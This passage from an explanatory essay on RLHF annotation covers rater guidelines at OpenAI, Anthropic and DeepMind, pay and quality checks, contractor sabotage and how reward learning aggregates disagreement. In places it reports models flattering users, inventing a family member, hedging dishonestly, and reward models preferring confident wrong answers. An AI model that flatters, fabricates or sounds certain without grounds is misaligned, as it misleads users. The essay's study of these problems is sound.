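Whether it does under standard training depends on the mix of raters. A question about abortion might have three answers, one in favor, one against and one that sets out both sides. If the raters are split evenly between the two camps and all rank the even-handed answer second, every pair of answers splits 50/50. The three answers then get equal rewards, and the model stays as it was. If the camps are 60/40, the larger camp's answer wins both of its comparisons. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that starts out equally likely to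 give each answer ends up giving that one about 93 percent of the time.

The outcome changes if 40 percent of raters are in each camp and 20 percent like the even-handed answer best. The even-handed answer then beats each partisan answer by 60 to 40, because the opposing camp and the raters in the middle both prefer it, and the model gives it about 97 percent of the time. A developer who wants even-handed answers from a pool of partisans therefore needs camps of similar size, some raters in the middle, and an even-handed answer for them to choose.

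## Writing the instructions for each job

A developer who wants even-handed answers could tell raters to prefer them, even if the raters are partisans. Such instructions put the developer's values into the data, and they can affect both the example answers and the ratings. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, wrote the instructions that InstructGPT's contractors used to write demonstrations and rank answers. Two contractors who disagree about religion may produce much the same data because both are trying to meet the researchers' standard.

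### InstructGPT's rules

Contractors had to judge whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and Ouyang and colleagues explained each term with examples. A helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" means American football. A truthful answer invents nothing and corrects false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should say that she didn't, rather than that the matter is unclear. Harm includes insults, threats, bad practical advice, encouragement to break the law, and damage to property, the environment or important institutions.

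Few people would object to most of these rules, but some reflect contested values. Sexual content breaks the rules only if the user didn't ask for it, and a team with stricter views would have left out that exception. The rule against promoting illegal activity depends on whose law applies, since helping someone get an abortion is legal in some countries and a crime in others.

When the three aims conflict, truthfulness and harmlessness usually come before helpfulness. But a rater should still prefer the more helpful answer if it meets three conditions:

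- It is much more helpful than the other answer.
- It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task isn't in a high-stakes field, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

In borderline cases, raters should ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

### One request, two answers

Suppose a user writes, "My sister won't come to my wedding because my fiancé has a different religion. Write her a message that will change her mind." Answer A is a warm message, ready to send, but it includes a claim the model made up, that most families get over such quarrels within a year. Answer B contains nothing false, but it advises the user to be patient instead of writing the message.

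B wins by default because it is more truthful, unless A meets all three conditions. A is much more helpful, since it contains the message the user asked for. It is arguably only slightly less truthful, since the invented claim is a passing remark. A quarrel about a wedding isn't on the list of high-stakes fields. A therefore probably wins, but a rater who thought the request was close to therapy, or who took the false claim more seriously, would choose B and be following the rules just as faithfully.

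Rules with several conditions can divide raters who largely agree. Suppose 80 percent of raters think A meets any given condition, and their judgments of the three conditions are independent. Then only

$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51$$

of them, or about half, will choose A. Two raters picked at random will agree about half the time, as often as if they had tossed coins.

The rules also don't address the moral question of whether the user should press her sister to set aside a religious objection. A rater could fall back on the tiebreak and imagine a customer assistant. Most people probably imagine someone polite and patient who keeps quiet about religion and wouldn't tell a customer that her sister had a point. If so, a rater who uses the tiebreak would be judging advice about a family's moral disagreement by the manners of a service job.

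A writer with the same rules would write the message and leave out the false claim. The three conditions would hardly matter, because they are for choosing between flawed answers, and a writer can usually avoid the flaw. A writer faces a conflict only when the request itself is the problem, such as when the user wants to threaten her sister. But the writer has to decide much that the rules leave open, such as whether the message should apologize, mention God or appeal to the parents' feelings.

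### Different priorities for training and testing

Contractors used the rules above to evaluate the finished models. When contractors produced the training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed the order for the final evaluation because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They had put off training the model to refuse requests, partly because different applications carry different risks and partly because a model might learn to refuse harmless requests too.

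Contractors therefore judged InstructGPT by priorities that it hadn't been trained to follow. In the example above, a contractor labeling training data would have chosen A without needing the three conditions. If the user had asked for a threat, a writer who put helpfulness first would have written one.

The finished model behaved much as these priorities would suggest. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was that it usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. But the order of priorities may not be the cause, since a model that is better at following instructions will also be better at following bad ones. Training a second model with the priorities reversed would have separated the two explanations, but the researchers didn't do this.

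### From an instruction to a habit

InstructGPT hedged when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came from their own request for epistemic humility (an awareness of the limits of one's knowledge). If they were right, this is the best-known case of an instruction becoming a trait of the model.

The arithmetic of training makes this plausible, and suggests that ratings had a larger effect than demonstrations. Suppose the same instruction leads 55 percent of writers to hedge on a simple question and 55 percent of raters to prefer a hedged answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations would make the model hedge 55 percent of the time. Preference optimization, starting from a model that hedges half the time, would raise the figure to 88 percent at a $\beta$ of 0.1 and to more than 99.9 percent at InstructGPT's 0.02.

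The excerpt that the researchers printed from the guidelines is less supportive. It contains no line about humility, and the Clinton example warns against hedging. InstructGPT made the same mistake when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there was no clear answer but many theories.

Ouyang and colleagues explain the socks example differently. They think the model tended to accept false premises because few of its training prompts contained any. If so, even a clear rule about false premises would have had little effect, because contractors would seldom have had a chance to apply it. A request for humility, by contrast, can affect almost any answer. An instruction's influence probably depends on both how often the prompts call for it and how firmly the employer states it.

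### Looser instructions at Anthropic

Anthropic gave its raters more freedom in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They hoped that varied judgments from a crowd would be about as useful as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers chose the same answer about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

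But the crowdworkers also received a page of detailed instructions. These said that the assistant should help as a friend or an expert would, be polite, friendly and suitably humble, and decline highly inappropriate requests. Workers were told never to reward invented statistics or a claim to have looked something up. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat, and the assistant replies that it has just consulted its son Cody, the family's expert on animals. Workers were to treat this as dishonest, since an AI has no son. The researchers also discussed hard cases with their regular workers on Slack, and suggested that workers ask the model whether it had a family and encourage it to admit that it was an AI.

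Anthropic thus left its two main terms fairly open but prescribed much of the model's character. It also chose a different role for the assistant. A friend might well tell the user that her sister has a point, but a customer assistant probably wouldn't. Neither company tested how much this choice of words mattered.

Anthropic's detailed instructions prohibited answers in which the assistant made up a family but had no similar rule about opinions, and the trained model was inconsistent about giving them. It called plastic straws unnecessary and harmful to the environment, but when asked whether one skin color was better than another, it replied that it was just an AI assistant and had no opinion. Raters may have liked an opinion on the first question and an evasion on the second, but the paper doesn't trace either answer to its source.

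The instructions about honesty only partly worked. Crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, although the researchers had told them to be very suspicious of links. In a test using two answers written by Anthropic's researchers, the reward model also strongly preferred a confident but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections to an admission of ignorance. The reward model had been trained only on answers written by models, which may explain the mistake.

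Instructions about honesty are easier for writers to follow than for raters. A writer only has to avoid making things up, while a rater has to notice what the model has made up, which may mean opening every link in an answer.

To collect data on harm, Bai and colleagues instructed crowdworkers to provoke the model and then choose the more harmful of its two answers. The conversation continued from that answer, so it tended to get worse. The researchers concluded that this method explored bad behavior thoroughly but was probably not ideal for teaching good behavior, and they recommended that others mostly have raters choose the better answer.

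### Sparrow's 23 rules

DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, went furthest toward detailed rules with Sparrow, a chatbot that answered questions with the help of web searches. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) divides good behavior into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." The researchers based the rules on research into harmful language and consulted a company lawyer about those on legal, medical and financial advice. A rater received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and judged whether it had. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several replies.

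One rule forbids Sparrow from claiming "preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs". The Anthropic model's remark about straws would break this rule. Even a rater who enjoys talking to a chatbot with opinions would have to mark the remark as a violation, so the company's view of what a chatbot should be replaces the rater's.

To see whether specific rules helped, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations in which raters tried to make a model misbehave. About half of the attempts targeted a specific rule, and the rest targeted a general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then judged whether each conversation broke each rule, with two people making each judgment. They agreed more about whether any specific harm rule had been broken (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether the general rule had been broken (0.37).

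Detailed instructions seem to help when they replace a vague judgment with a simpler one, but may not when they add more vague judgments. For each of Sparrow's rules, raters answer a fairly simple question about the text. For InstructGPT's test, they have to decide what counts as "much" and "slightly" and then combine the results, which may be why more conditions meant less agreement in the wedding example.

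Specific rules also directed raters' attention. Few tried to get the model to give financial advice unless they were assigned that rule, even though everyone saw it on the list of harms. The general rule was still useful, because at least 19 of the conversations that targeted it revealed harms that no specific rule covered, all involving dangerous or false information.

Better agreement means raters applied DeepMind's definitions more consistently, which doesn't make the definitions right. If a rule classed every mention of God as harmful, raters could apply it almost perfectly.

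Rules for raters are also limited because a rater judges one conversation at a time. A rater can catch a chatbot saying that women don't make good scientists, but can't see that it rarely mentions women when people ask about notable scientists. Reinforcement learning made Sparrow follow its rules better, but it also raised the model's average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10 on ambiguous questions in a test of stereotypes. On this scale, 0 is an even balance and 1 means choosing the stereotype every time. Much of the increase seems to have come from the trained model answering "I don't know" less often.

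OpenAI had also moved toward narrower questions. Early in the InstructGPT project, contractors marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped this label because it required too much speculation about how someone might use the text. They replaced it with questions such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Contractors also recorded whether it expressed an opinion or a moral judgment.

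### When the criteria are left open

Developers often give expert raters few or no criteria because they believe experts know best what makes a good answer in their field. The reward model is then supposed to learn the criteria from the experts' choices. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) estimated what such raters had favored in two datasets of answers to scientific questions. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 by 31 annotators with doctoral-level training.

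The table gives the change in an answer's chance of being preferred when its lead over the other answer on one feature rises by one standard deviation, with the other features held constant:

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| More mismatches between citations and reference list | Not measured | −10.1 points |
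| Greater length | No clear effect | +21.4 points |

Both groups preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall. The ResearchQA raters also sensibly penalized citations that didn't match the reference list. But length influenced their choices most, while it had no clear effect in SciArena. The datasets differ in their raters, questions and models, so the contrast may not come from the raters alone. These are also correlations, and a rater who seems to dislike citations may just prefer text that is easier to read.

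Hou and colleagues warn that even experts can take shortcuts when judging citations, and recommend giving them clear criteria and tools for checking sources. Open criteria let raters' values influence the ratings more, but they do the same for habits the raters might not defend. For example, a reward model trained on the ResearchQA ratings could learn to favor long answers although nobody had asked for them. Writers with open instructions have habits too, but a developer can see how long their demonstrations are, while the developer has to infer why a rater chose one answer over another.

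### Extension, evidence and authority

How much freedom raters should have depends on their role, which Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom make clear. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Raters may extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about a community's views. Or they may represent the public, with some authority to decide how the model should behave.

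Each role calls for a different instruction. Take a rater who is judging an answer that contains a joke about priests:

| Role of the rater | A suitable question | If the developer disagrees with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this joke fit company policy? | The developer can overrule the rater |
| Evidence | Would most people in your community find this joke offensive? | The developer has a reason to reconsider its belief |
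| Authority | Should the model be allowed to tell this joke? | The developer has a reason to comply, even if its belief is unchanged |

The same person could answer no to the first question and yes to the second and third. A rater who is asked only whether the joke is "harmless" doesn't know which question to answer. Coyne makes this criticism of many guidelines, including InstructGPT's. Some raters will guess the company's view, some will give their own and some will consider their neighbors' views. The data then combine answers to different questions, a problem Coyne calls fragmentation.

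Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters often disagree, but offers no experiment. Evidence from the InstructGPT contractors is inconclusive. All 19 who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, yet the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. People can be confident that they understand an instruction and still interpret it differently. A developer could test Coyne's suggestion cheaply by giving similar groups the same comparisons and asking each group a different one of the three questions.

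Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, partly because OpenAI screened contractors for agreement with its researchers. Coyne classes both Anthropic's project and Sparrow as evidence, though the label is debatable for Sparrow. Raters could report whether the chatbot claimed to have feelings, but DeepMind decided that such a claim should count as a harm, so the raters supplied evidence about whether the model met DeepMind's standard.

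A company can't coherently treat raters as representatives of the public and also remove those who disagree with its researchers. If it removes them but still says the raters represent the public, it may appear to have handed over responsibility for decisions that it still controls.

Coyne therefore recommends separate procedures for different qualities. The company may choose the model's tone, because the model is its product. Medical experts should provide evidence about doses, and members of a community should provide evidence about what they find offensive. A representative group should have authority over how the model handles political controversies, including whether it takes a stance or declines to answer. Raters for Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset already score correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately from helpfulness, but scoring qualities separately doesn't settle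 whose standard raters should apply to each one.

The proposal for political questions is the most contentious, because it's hard to see how hired raters could have authority over the company that pays them. Coyne replies that organizations can create bodies with power over themselves, as governments do with independent agencies. A company would have to choose random or representative raters and agree to accept their decisions. This is possible in principle, but a company gives up very little authority if it can still rewrite the question or discard the ratings.

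The authority role also suits raters better than writers. A developer can collect many people's ratings of the same answers and count them like votes, but a prompt usually has only one demonstration, and Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority. Randomly chosen writers might represent the public as a group, but supervised fine-tuning would then tend to reproduce each view about as often as the writers expressed it, so each user would in effect get the view of one randomly chosen writer. Writers can easily fill the other two roles. A writer can compose the answer that the company would want, and a doctor can write down what they know about a dose.

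### Recent instructions

OpenAI now publishes much of the standard it wants its models to meet. In May 2024 it released the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and said it intended to use it as guidance for the researchers and trainers who work on human feedback. In Coyne's terms, this makes raters extensions of the company. Anyone can read the Model Spec and object to it, unlike a private conversation between researchers and contractors. But raters also work from internal instructions for particular projects, which outsiders usually learn about only through leaks.

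Some leaked instructions are openly political. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had told the workers training its chatbot Grok to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Raters given these instructions might rank two answers about racism differently from raters told to be neutral, even if both groups held the same opinions.

Other leaks concern the model's manner. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the replies. According to internal documents, they were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree with users, and not to present itself as human. Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported, based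 on another internal document, that OpenAI had more than ten thousand contractors across its projects.

OpenAI has strong reasons to care about sycophancy, since plaintiffs in several lawsuits allege that the flattery of an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides. Under the instruction, raters are supposed to mark down flattering answers even if they might otherwise like them. A reply that praised the bride's courage before drafting the message to her sister might score well with raters who judged it by what they would like to hear from a customer assistant. A Project Lily contractor would have to decide whether the praise was kindness or flattery, and might have to mark the reply down.

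The instruction about human-like behavior has precedents from 2022, when DeepMind forbade Sparrow to claim feelings and Anthropic told raters not to reward a model for stories about a son named Cody. It is probably easier for raters to follow than for writers, because raters only have to notice when a model claims to love a recipe, while writers who love the recipe have to remember to leave their own experience of eating it out of the answer.

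## Pay, speed and quality checks

A rater who is told not to reward invented sources needs time to open the links, and a writer who is told to avoid false claims needs time to look things up. Whether they take that time depends partly on how the company pays them and checks their work.

WebGPT's contractors needed about 15 minutes for a demonstration and 10 for a comparison, according to Nakano and colleagues. If a company set a price per task from these times at $20 an hour, it would pay $5 for a demonstration and $3.33 for a comparison. A writer who typed a short, formulaic answer in five minutes would then earn $60 an hour, while a rater who glanced at both answers and clicked after a minute would earn $200. Rushing used to pay raters more than writers because even a hasty writer had to type something, but a writer who now pastes in a chatbot's answer after a minute would earn $300 an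 hour.

Careless demonstrations are easier to catch than careless ratings, because a reader can see when a demonstration is short or formulaic, but a careless rating looks the same as a careful one.

### Hourly pay and piecework

OpenAI paid WebGPT's contractors by the hour. Comparisons took a long time because the full procedure had seven steps, in which raters judged how trustworthy each source was and marked how well the sources supported each claim. For most of the project, raters had to complete all seven in only one comparison out of ten. In the others, they could skip everything except the final verdict, and being paid per comparison would have given them a reason to do so every time.

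The researchers also gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours, checked their work by hand and later asked contractors which shortcuts they used. Most survey respondents said the pay was fair, but the survey went only to people who had completed at least 32 tasks, so it left out anyone who had quit early.

In Anthropic's 2022 project, workers from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, earned a fee per task, while those from Upwork could earn an hourly rate. The two groups of regular workers were similar in size, yet Bai and colleagues found that the MTurk group usually supplied 80 to 85 percent of a week's comparisons, about four to six times as many per person as the Upwork group. The researchers attributed this to MTurk workers choosing to do more work and to pay that encouraged quicker conversations. The figures don't show how much of the difference came from haste, but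 even if everyone rated with equal care, the reward model was trained mostly on comparisons from workers paid per task.

Anthropic tried to keep piecework fair by setting rates well above California's minimum wage and raising them when a slower model made tasks take longer. In the last phase, it also let Upwork workers rewrite one of the model's answers, and the rewrite counted as better than the original. Rewriting an answer takes much longer than clicking to choose one, so it suits people on hourly pay. Fewer than 10 percent of that phase's comparisons came from these rewrites.

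### Time limits on hourly work

An hourly wage removes the reason to rush only if the employer sets no target time. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that people checking answers by Bard, an early Google chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes. In one task, they received AI-generated text and its sources, and Google warned in a document that the text might misrepresent the sources or add information that wasn't in them.

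*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes such work in the United States. The Communications Workers of America, a union, produced it with the group TechEquity from a survey of 160 data workers and 15 interviews. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt that the estimate was often too short for accurate work. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training.

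The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435. Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for that time. Three unpaid hours a week would reduce the median worker's effective wage to about $13.60 an hour, and eight would reduce it to about $11.80.

A union has an interest in these findings, and the term "data workers" includes people who do other jobs, such as rating search results. The survey is reasonable evidence that many people feel rushed, but it didn't measure how rushing affects their ratings.

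Better-qualified workers don't necessarily earn much more. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reported that raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. One of the first super raters, a former schoolteacher, graded and rewrote model answers, so some of these workers do both jobs for the same pay and under the same time limits.

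### Cues that raters can see quickly

A rater in a hurry has to judge by what is visible at a glance, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. Most of the evidence that raters respond to these cues comes from comparing answers, not pay schemes, so it doesn't show that piecework is the cause. The doctoral-level annotators in ResearchQA, who were not typical pieceworkers, also strongly favored longer answers.

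The clearest older evidence, from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), concerns confidence. Researchers instructed models to sound more or less assertive, then compared the errors that crowdworkers marked with those that experts marked. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors and inconsistencies, and they missed more when an answer sounded confident. This could affect a model's character as well as its accuracy. If hurried raters mistake confidence for knowledge, they will teach the model to sound certain when an honest answer would express doubt.

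Length has attracted more research, and recent results suggest that it affects people's choices less than is commonly thought. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent bias toward longer answers, but the average difference was slight, and length alone couldn't distinguish the answers people preferred from the ones they rejected. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that reinforcement learning exaggerated a slight preference for longer answers.

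Reward models no longer all favor longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them on school mathematics problems, which can be solved correctly at different lengths. An older reward model favored wordy solutions, while some of the best recent ones had overcorrected and penalized them. Corrections can also remove preferences that people actually hold. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 result in which two methods of correcting for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had favored the longer answer. The paper itself argues that a reward model usually relies on several superficial features at once, so removing one pushes training toward the others.

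Raters' tastes don't explain every quirk of a reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how four reward models and people chose between pairs of answers in which one answer had an added feature. The models' choices were closest to people's when that feature was structure, with an error of about 15 percent. The models chose answers with jargon or vague statements considerably more often than people did. So raters' tastes may largely explain why language models produce so much structured text, but they explain the jargon less well.

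Agreement with the user is the cue most directly related to values. *Reward Bias Substitution* also points to evidence from 2023 and 2026 that raters reward sycophantic answers. Raters who favor agreement teach the model to take whichever stance the user already has, rather than a fixed stance such as support for immigration. In Anthropic's project, crowdworkers wrote the messages and then judged the replies, so an agreeable answer agreed with the rater. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily judge replies to other people, which should make flattery easier to notice.

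Quick judgments can still be good ones. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers assessed legal work that a Claude model had produced at three intended levels of quality. They compared some answers in pairs and scored others against detailed lists of criteria. Comparing took less than half as long as scoring and matched the intended order 67 percent of the time, against 54 percent for scoring and 50 percent for chance. An experienced person judging by overall impression can evidently notice something that a checklist misses.

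### Contractors who use AI

In September 2026, Cox reported that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several for using AI in their work. One contractor said that this happened "all the time" and that using AI was the surest way to lose the job. Another, who had been dismissed, admitted using AI for "a little boost" and called the work joyless. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which hires experts to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches doing so.

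Nobody knows how common the practice is. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40 percent of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. That estimate is old and comes from a different workforce, so it is weak evidence about specialists in 2026.

When a writer pastes in a chatbot's answer, it defeats the purpose of choosing that writer. The company may have hired a doctor for their judgment about end-of-life care and received a chatbot's judgment under the doctor's name. Raters can use chatbots too. Cox described how Project Lily contractors first summarize what the user wants, then rate several answers and write critiques. The written parts give a reviewer something to check, which a click doesn't, but they also give a tired contractor a reason to consult a chatbot, which may end up choosing the answer as well.

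An internal document told reviewers of this work not to use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable. It told them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and not to tell contractors what had made them suspicious. Signs of AI use included repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work.

The advice about patterns is sensible because even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and that reviewers catch 80 percent of them but also wrongly suspect 5 percent of the others. They would flag 80 people correctly and 45 incorrectly, so more than a third of the suspects would be innocent. Secrecy makes evasion harder, but it also makes it harder for those 45 people to defend themselves. Honest writers may start to avoid any phrasing that looks artificial, and the model would then learn from this more cautious writing.

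### Checks that need a right answer

Checking is easiest when a task has a correct answer. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people work out whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers, partly because of inattention, but still had to pay them. This raised the cost of 100 usable labels from about $41 to $93, compared with about $69 when local students did the work.

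Ratings have no correct answer to check against, so managers usually mix in items with "golden labels", choices that researchers have made carefully in advance, and score each rater against them. Bai and colleagues found this method hard to apply to open-ended conversations. They tried having crowdworkers review one another's choices instead, but people who often discussed difficult topics received lower agreement scores because the choice between answers was harder. Dismissing workers with low scores would have removed some of the people who raised the hardest questions.

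Anthropic instead spot-checked its crowdworkers' writing, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. The evidence for this guess is weak. The researchers found that people's performance as reviewers was a poor guide to the quality of their conversations.

Fraizer reported that GlobalLogic expected content moderators to maintain 97 percent accuracy while forbidding them to ask each other too many questions. That target may be realistic when the rules are clear. But WebGPT's raters matched the researchers' choices only 74 percent of the time, so raters could meet a 97 percent target for comparisons only by guessing what the researchers wanted.

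### Random ratings and bad demonstrations

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had trained models for various AI companies and admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

The arithmetic mostly supports the contractor. Let $p$ be the share of careful raters who prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$, and let $e$ be the share of ratings that are careless. The share of all ratings that favor $A$ is then

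$$s_{\text{random}} = (1-e)\,p + \frac{e}{2}, \qquad s_{\text{reversed}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

and the reward gap is $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. The table uses $p = 0.7$ and adds the effect of the same share of bad demonstrations:

| Share of careless work | Reward gap, random ratings | Reward gap, reversed ratings | Bad answers after SFT on bad demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0% |
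| 10% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 10% |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 30% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0 | 50% |

A reversed rating does as much damage as two random ones, but preference optimization largely makes up for the loss. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives $A$ more than 99 percent of the time when 30 percent of ratings are random, and 96 percent when 30 percent are reversed. One saboteur among 300 equally productive raters would reduce the gap between ratings for $A$ and $B$ by less than 1 percent. A saboteur could do more damage if a few people did much of the work, as they did for WebGPT.

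Random ratings do more harm where careful raters agree. If 99 percent of careful raters would reject an answer because it contains an invented fact, the reward gap should be about 4.6. If 10 percent of ratings are random, the gap falls to 2.8. The reward model still penalizes the invented fact, but the answer's other qualities can more easily outweigh the smaller penalty.

Bad demonstrations don't cancel out in this way, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate each one. If a tenth of writers paste in the same stock paragraph, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes those cases, the model will learn to produce it about a tenth of the time. If 70 percent of raters then prefer a careful answer, preference optimization at the same $\beta$ reduces the paragraph's share to about 0.002 percent. But if the paragraph is long and confident and 60 percent of hurried raters prefer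 it, its share rises to about 87 percent.

Shortcuts that many raters share do more harm than random choices because they bias the ratings in one direction. Suppose that $A$ is honest but hesitant, $B$ is confident but wrong, and 70 percent of careful raters choose $A$. If 30 percent of all ratings come from people who always pick the confident answer, $A$ receives only 49 percent of the total, and the reward model learns to score $B$ higher. Random ratings could not reverse the preference this way, because they would split about evenly between the two answers.

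### Could strain change what raters prefer?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distress could be another shared influence. They hypothesize that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation and postpone practical advice. People who work for the same supplier may read similar disturbing material on similar schedules, so their preferences could shift together.

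If strain affects a share $f$ of ratings and raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by $\delta$, the overall preference moves from $p_0$ to

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the reward gap grows by about 0.12. More ratings under the same conditions wouldn't reduce the shift. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, a model that began undecided would give the validating answer 77 percent of the time.

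These numbers are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no evidence that the shift has occurred in any model. Most of what they cite about psychological strain concerns content moderators, who may spend whole days looking at violence and abuse. Much less is known about strain among people who rate chatbot answers.

They propose an audit that outsiders could run on public models. If the hypothesis is right, models whose raters worked under strain should be unusually validating on prompts about trauma or loneliness, but not on neutral requests for information. A general rise in warmth would count against the hypothesis. But deliberately training a model to comfort distressed users could produce much the same pattern.

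A more direct test would track whether individual raters' preference for validation grows as they read more distressing material, but only companies and their suppliers hold the necessary records. The conversations might also change over the same period, so an experiment would be the fairest test. A company could randomly assign raters to start the day with either distressing or ordinary conversations, then have both groups judge the same pairs of answers.

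## Handling disagreement among writers and among raters

Raters may choose different answers because they are tired or hurried, but careful raters may also disagree because they want different things from a model. A developer who wants to correct mistakes but respect real differences must first notice the disagreement and then work out its cause.

### One answer per prompt

Disagreement among writers usually goes unnoticed because each prompt normally has one demonstration by one person. If writers disagree about euthanasia, the dataset will contain supportive answers to some questions and neutral answers to others. Nobody can tell from the data whether the answers differ because the writers disagreed or because the questions were different. Either way, the model learns the mixture during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer could have three people answer every prompt, but that would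 triple the cost, and the developer couldn't combine three essays by counting them like votes.

Ratings are easier to compare than example answers because two people can choose between the same two answers. In one dataset of summaries, raters split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about where to go on a road trip, but were unanimous about another pair (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023, *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

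Developers often collect only one rating per comparison, so they can't tell whether raters would have split evenly or agreed unanimously. To save money, OpenAI gave most InstructGPT comparisons to a single contractor. Stiennon and colleagues usually did the same, although 10 to 20 percent of each contractor's questions came from a shared pool.

### Two groups and three answers

The same opinions can also lead to different results depending on whether people write answers or rate them. Suppose a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal. Answer A argues that it should, B sets out both sides, and C argues that it shouldn't. In a group, 55 percent of people rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A.

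If each of these people writes their favorite answer as a demonstration, 55 percent of the demonstrations will be A, 45 percent B, and none C. SFT will teach the model to answer in those proportions.

If they rate every pair instead, A beats B by 55 to 45 and beats C by 55 to 45, while everyone prefers B to C. The average win rates are

$$A: \frac{0.55+0.55}{2}=0.55 \qquad B: \frac{0.45+1}{2}=0.725 \qquad C: \frac{0.45+0}{2}=0.225$$

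B has the highest average, although most people prefer A to B.

A reward model has to give each answer a single number, and no three numbers can reproduce all three results. The best fit under the Bradley-Terry formula gives B a reward about 0.53 higher than A's, so it predicts that B will beat A 63 percent of the time, but B actually wins 45 percent of the time. If preference optimization with a $\beta$ of 0.1 starts from the writers' 55/45 mixture, the final model produces B more than 99 percent of the time.

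C determines this outcome even though it is nobody's favorite. If the raters had seen only A and B, A would have had the higher reward, and the final model would have given A about 90 percent of the time. Raters could easily see only A and B in practice, because a model trained on these writers' answers would rarely produce C.

B may be the right winner. Nobody ranks it last, while 45 percent rank A last, and many would say a chatbot should be even-handed about euthanasia. But a developer who trains on these ratings has adopted a voting rule, probably without knowing it.

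### Reward learning as a Borda count

The rule is the Borda count, in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives them points by position. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, 100 people in the example would give B 145 points, A 110 and C 45. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward learning ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count when the raters differ in ways the data don't record. They call these unrecorded influences "hidden context", which can include the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied and random lapses of judgment.

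The reason is fairly simple. When a reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible, each answer $a$ satisfies

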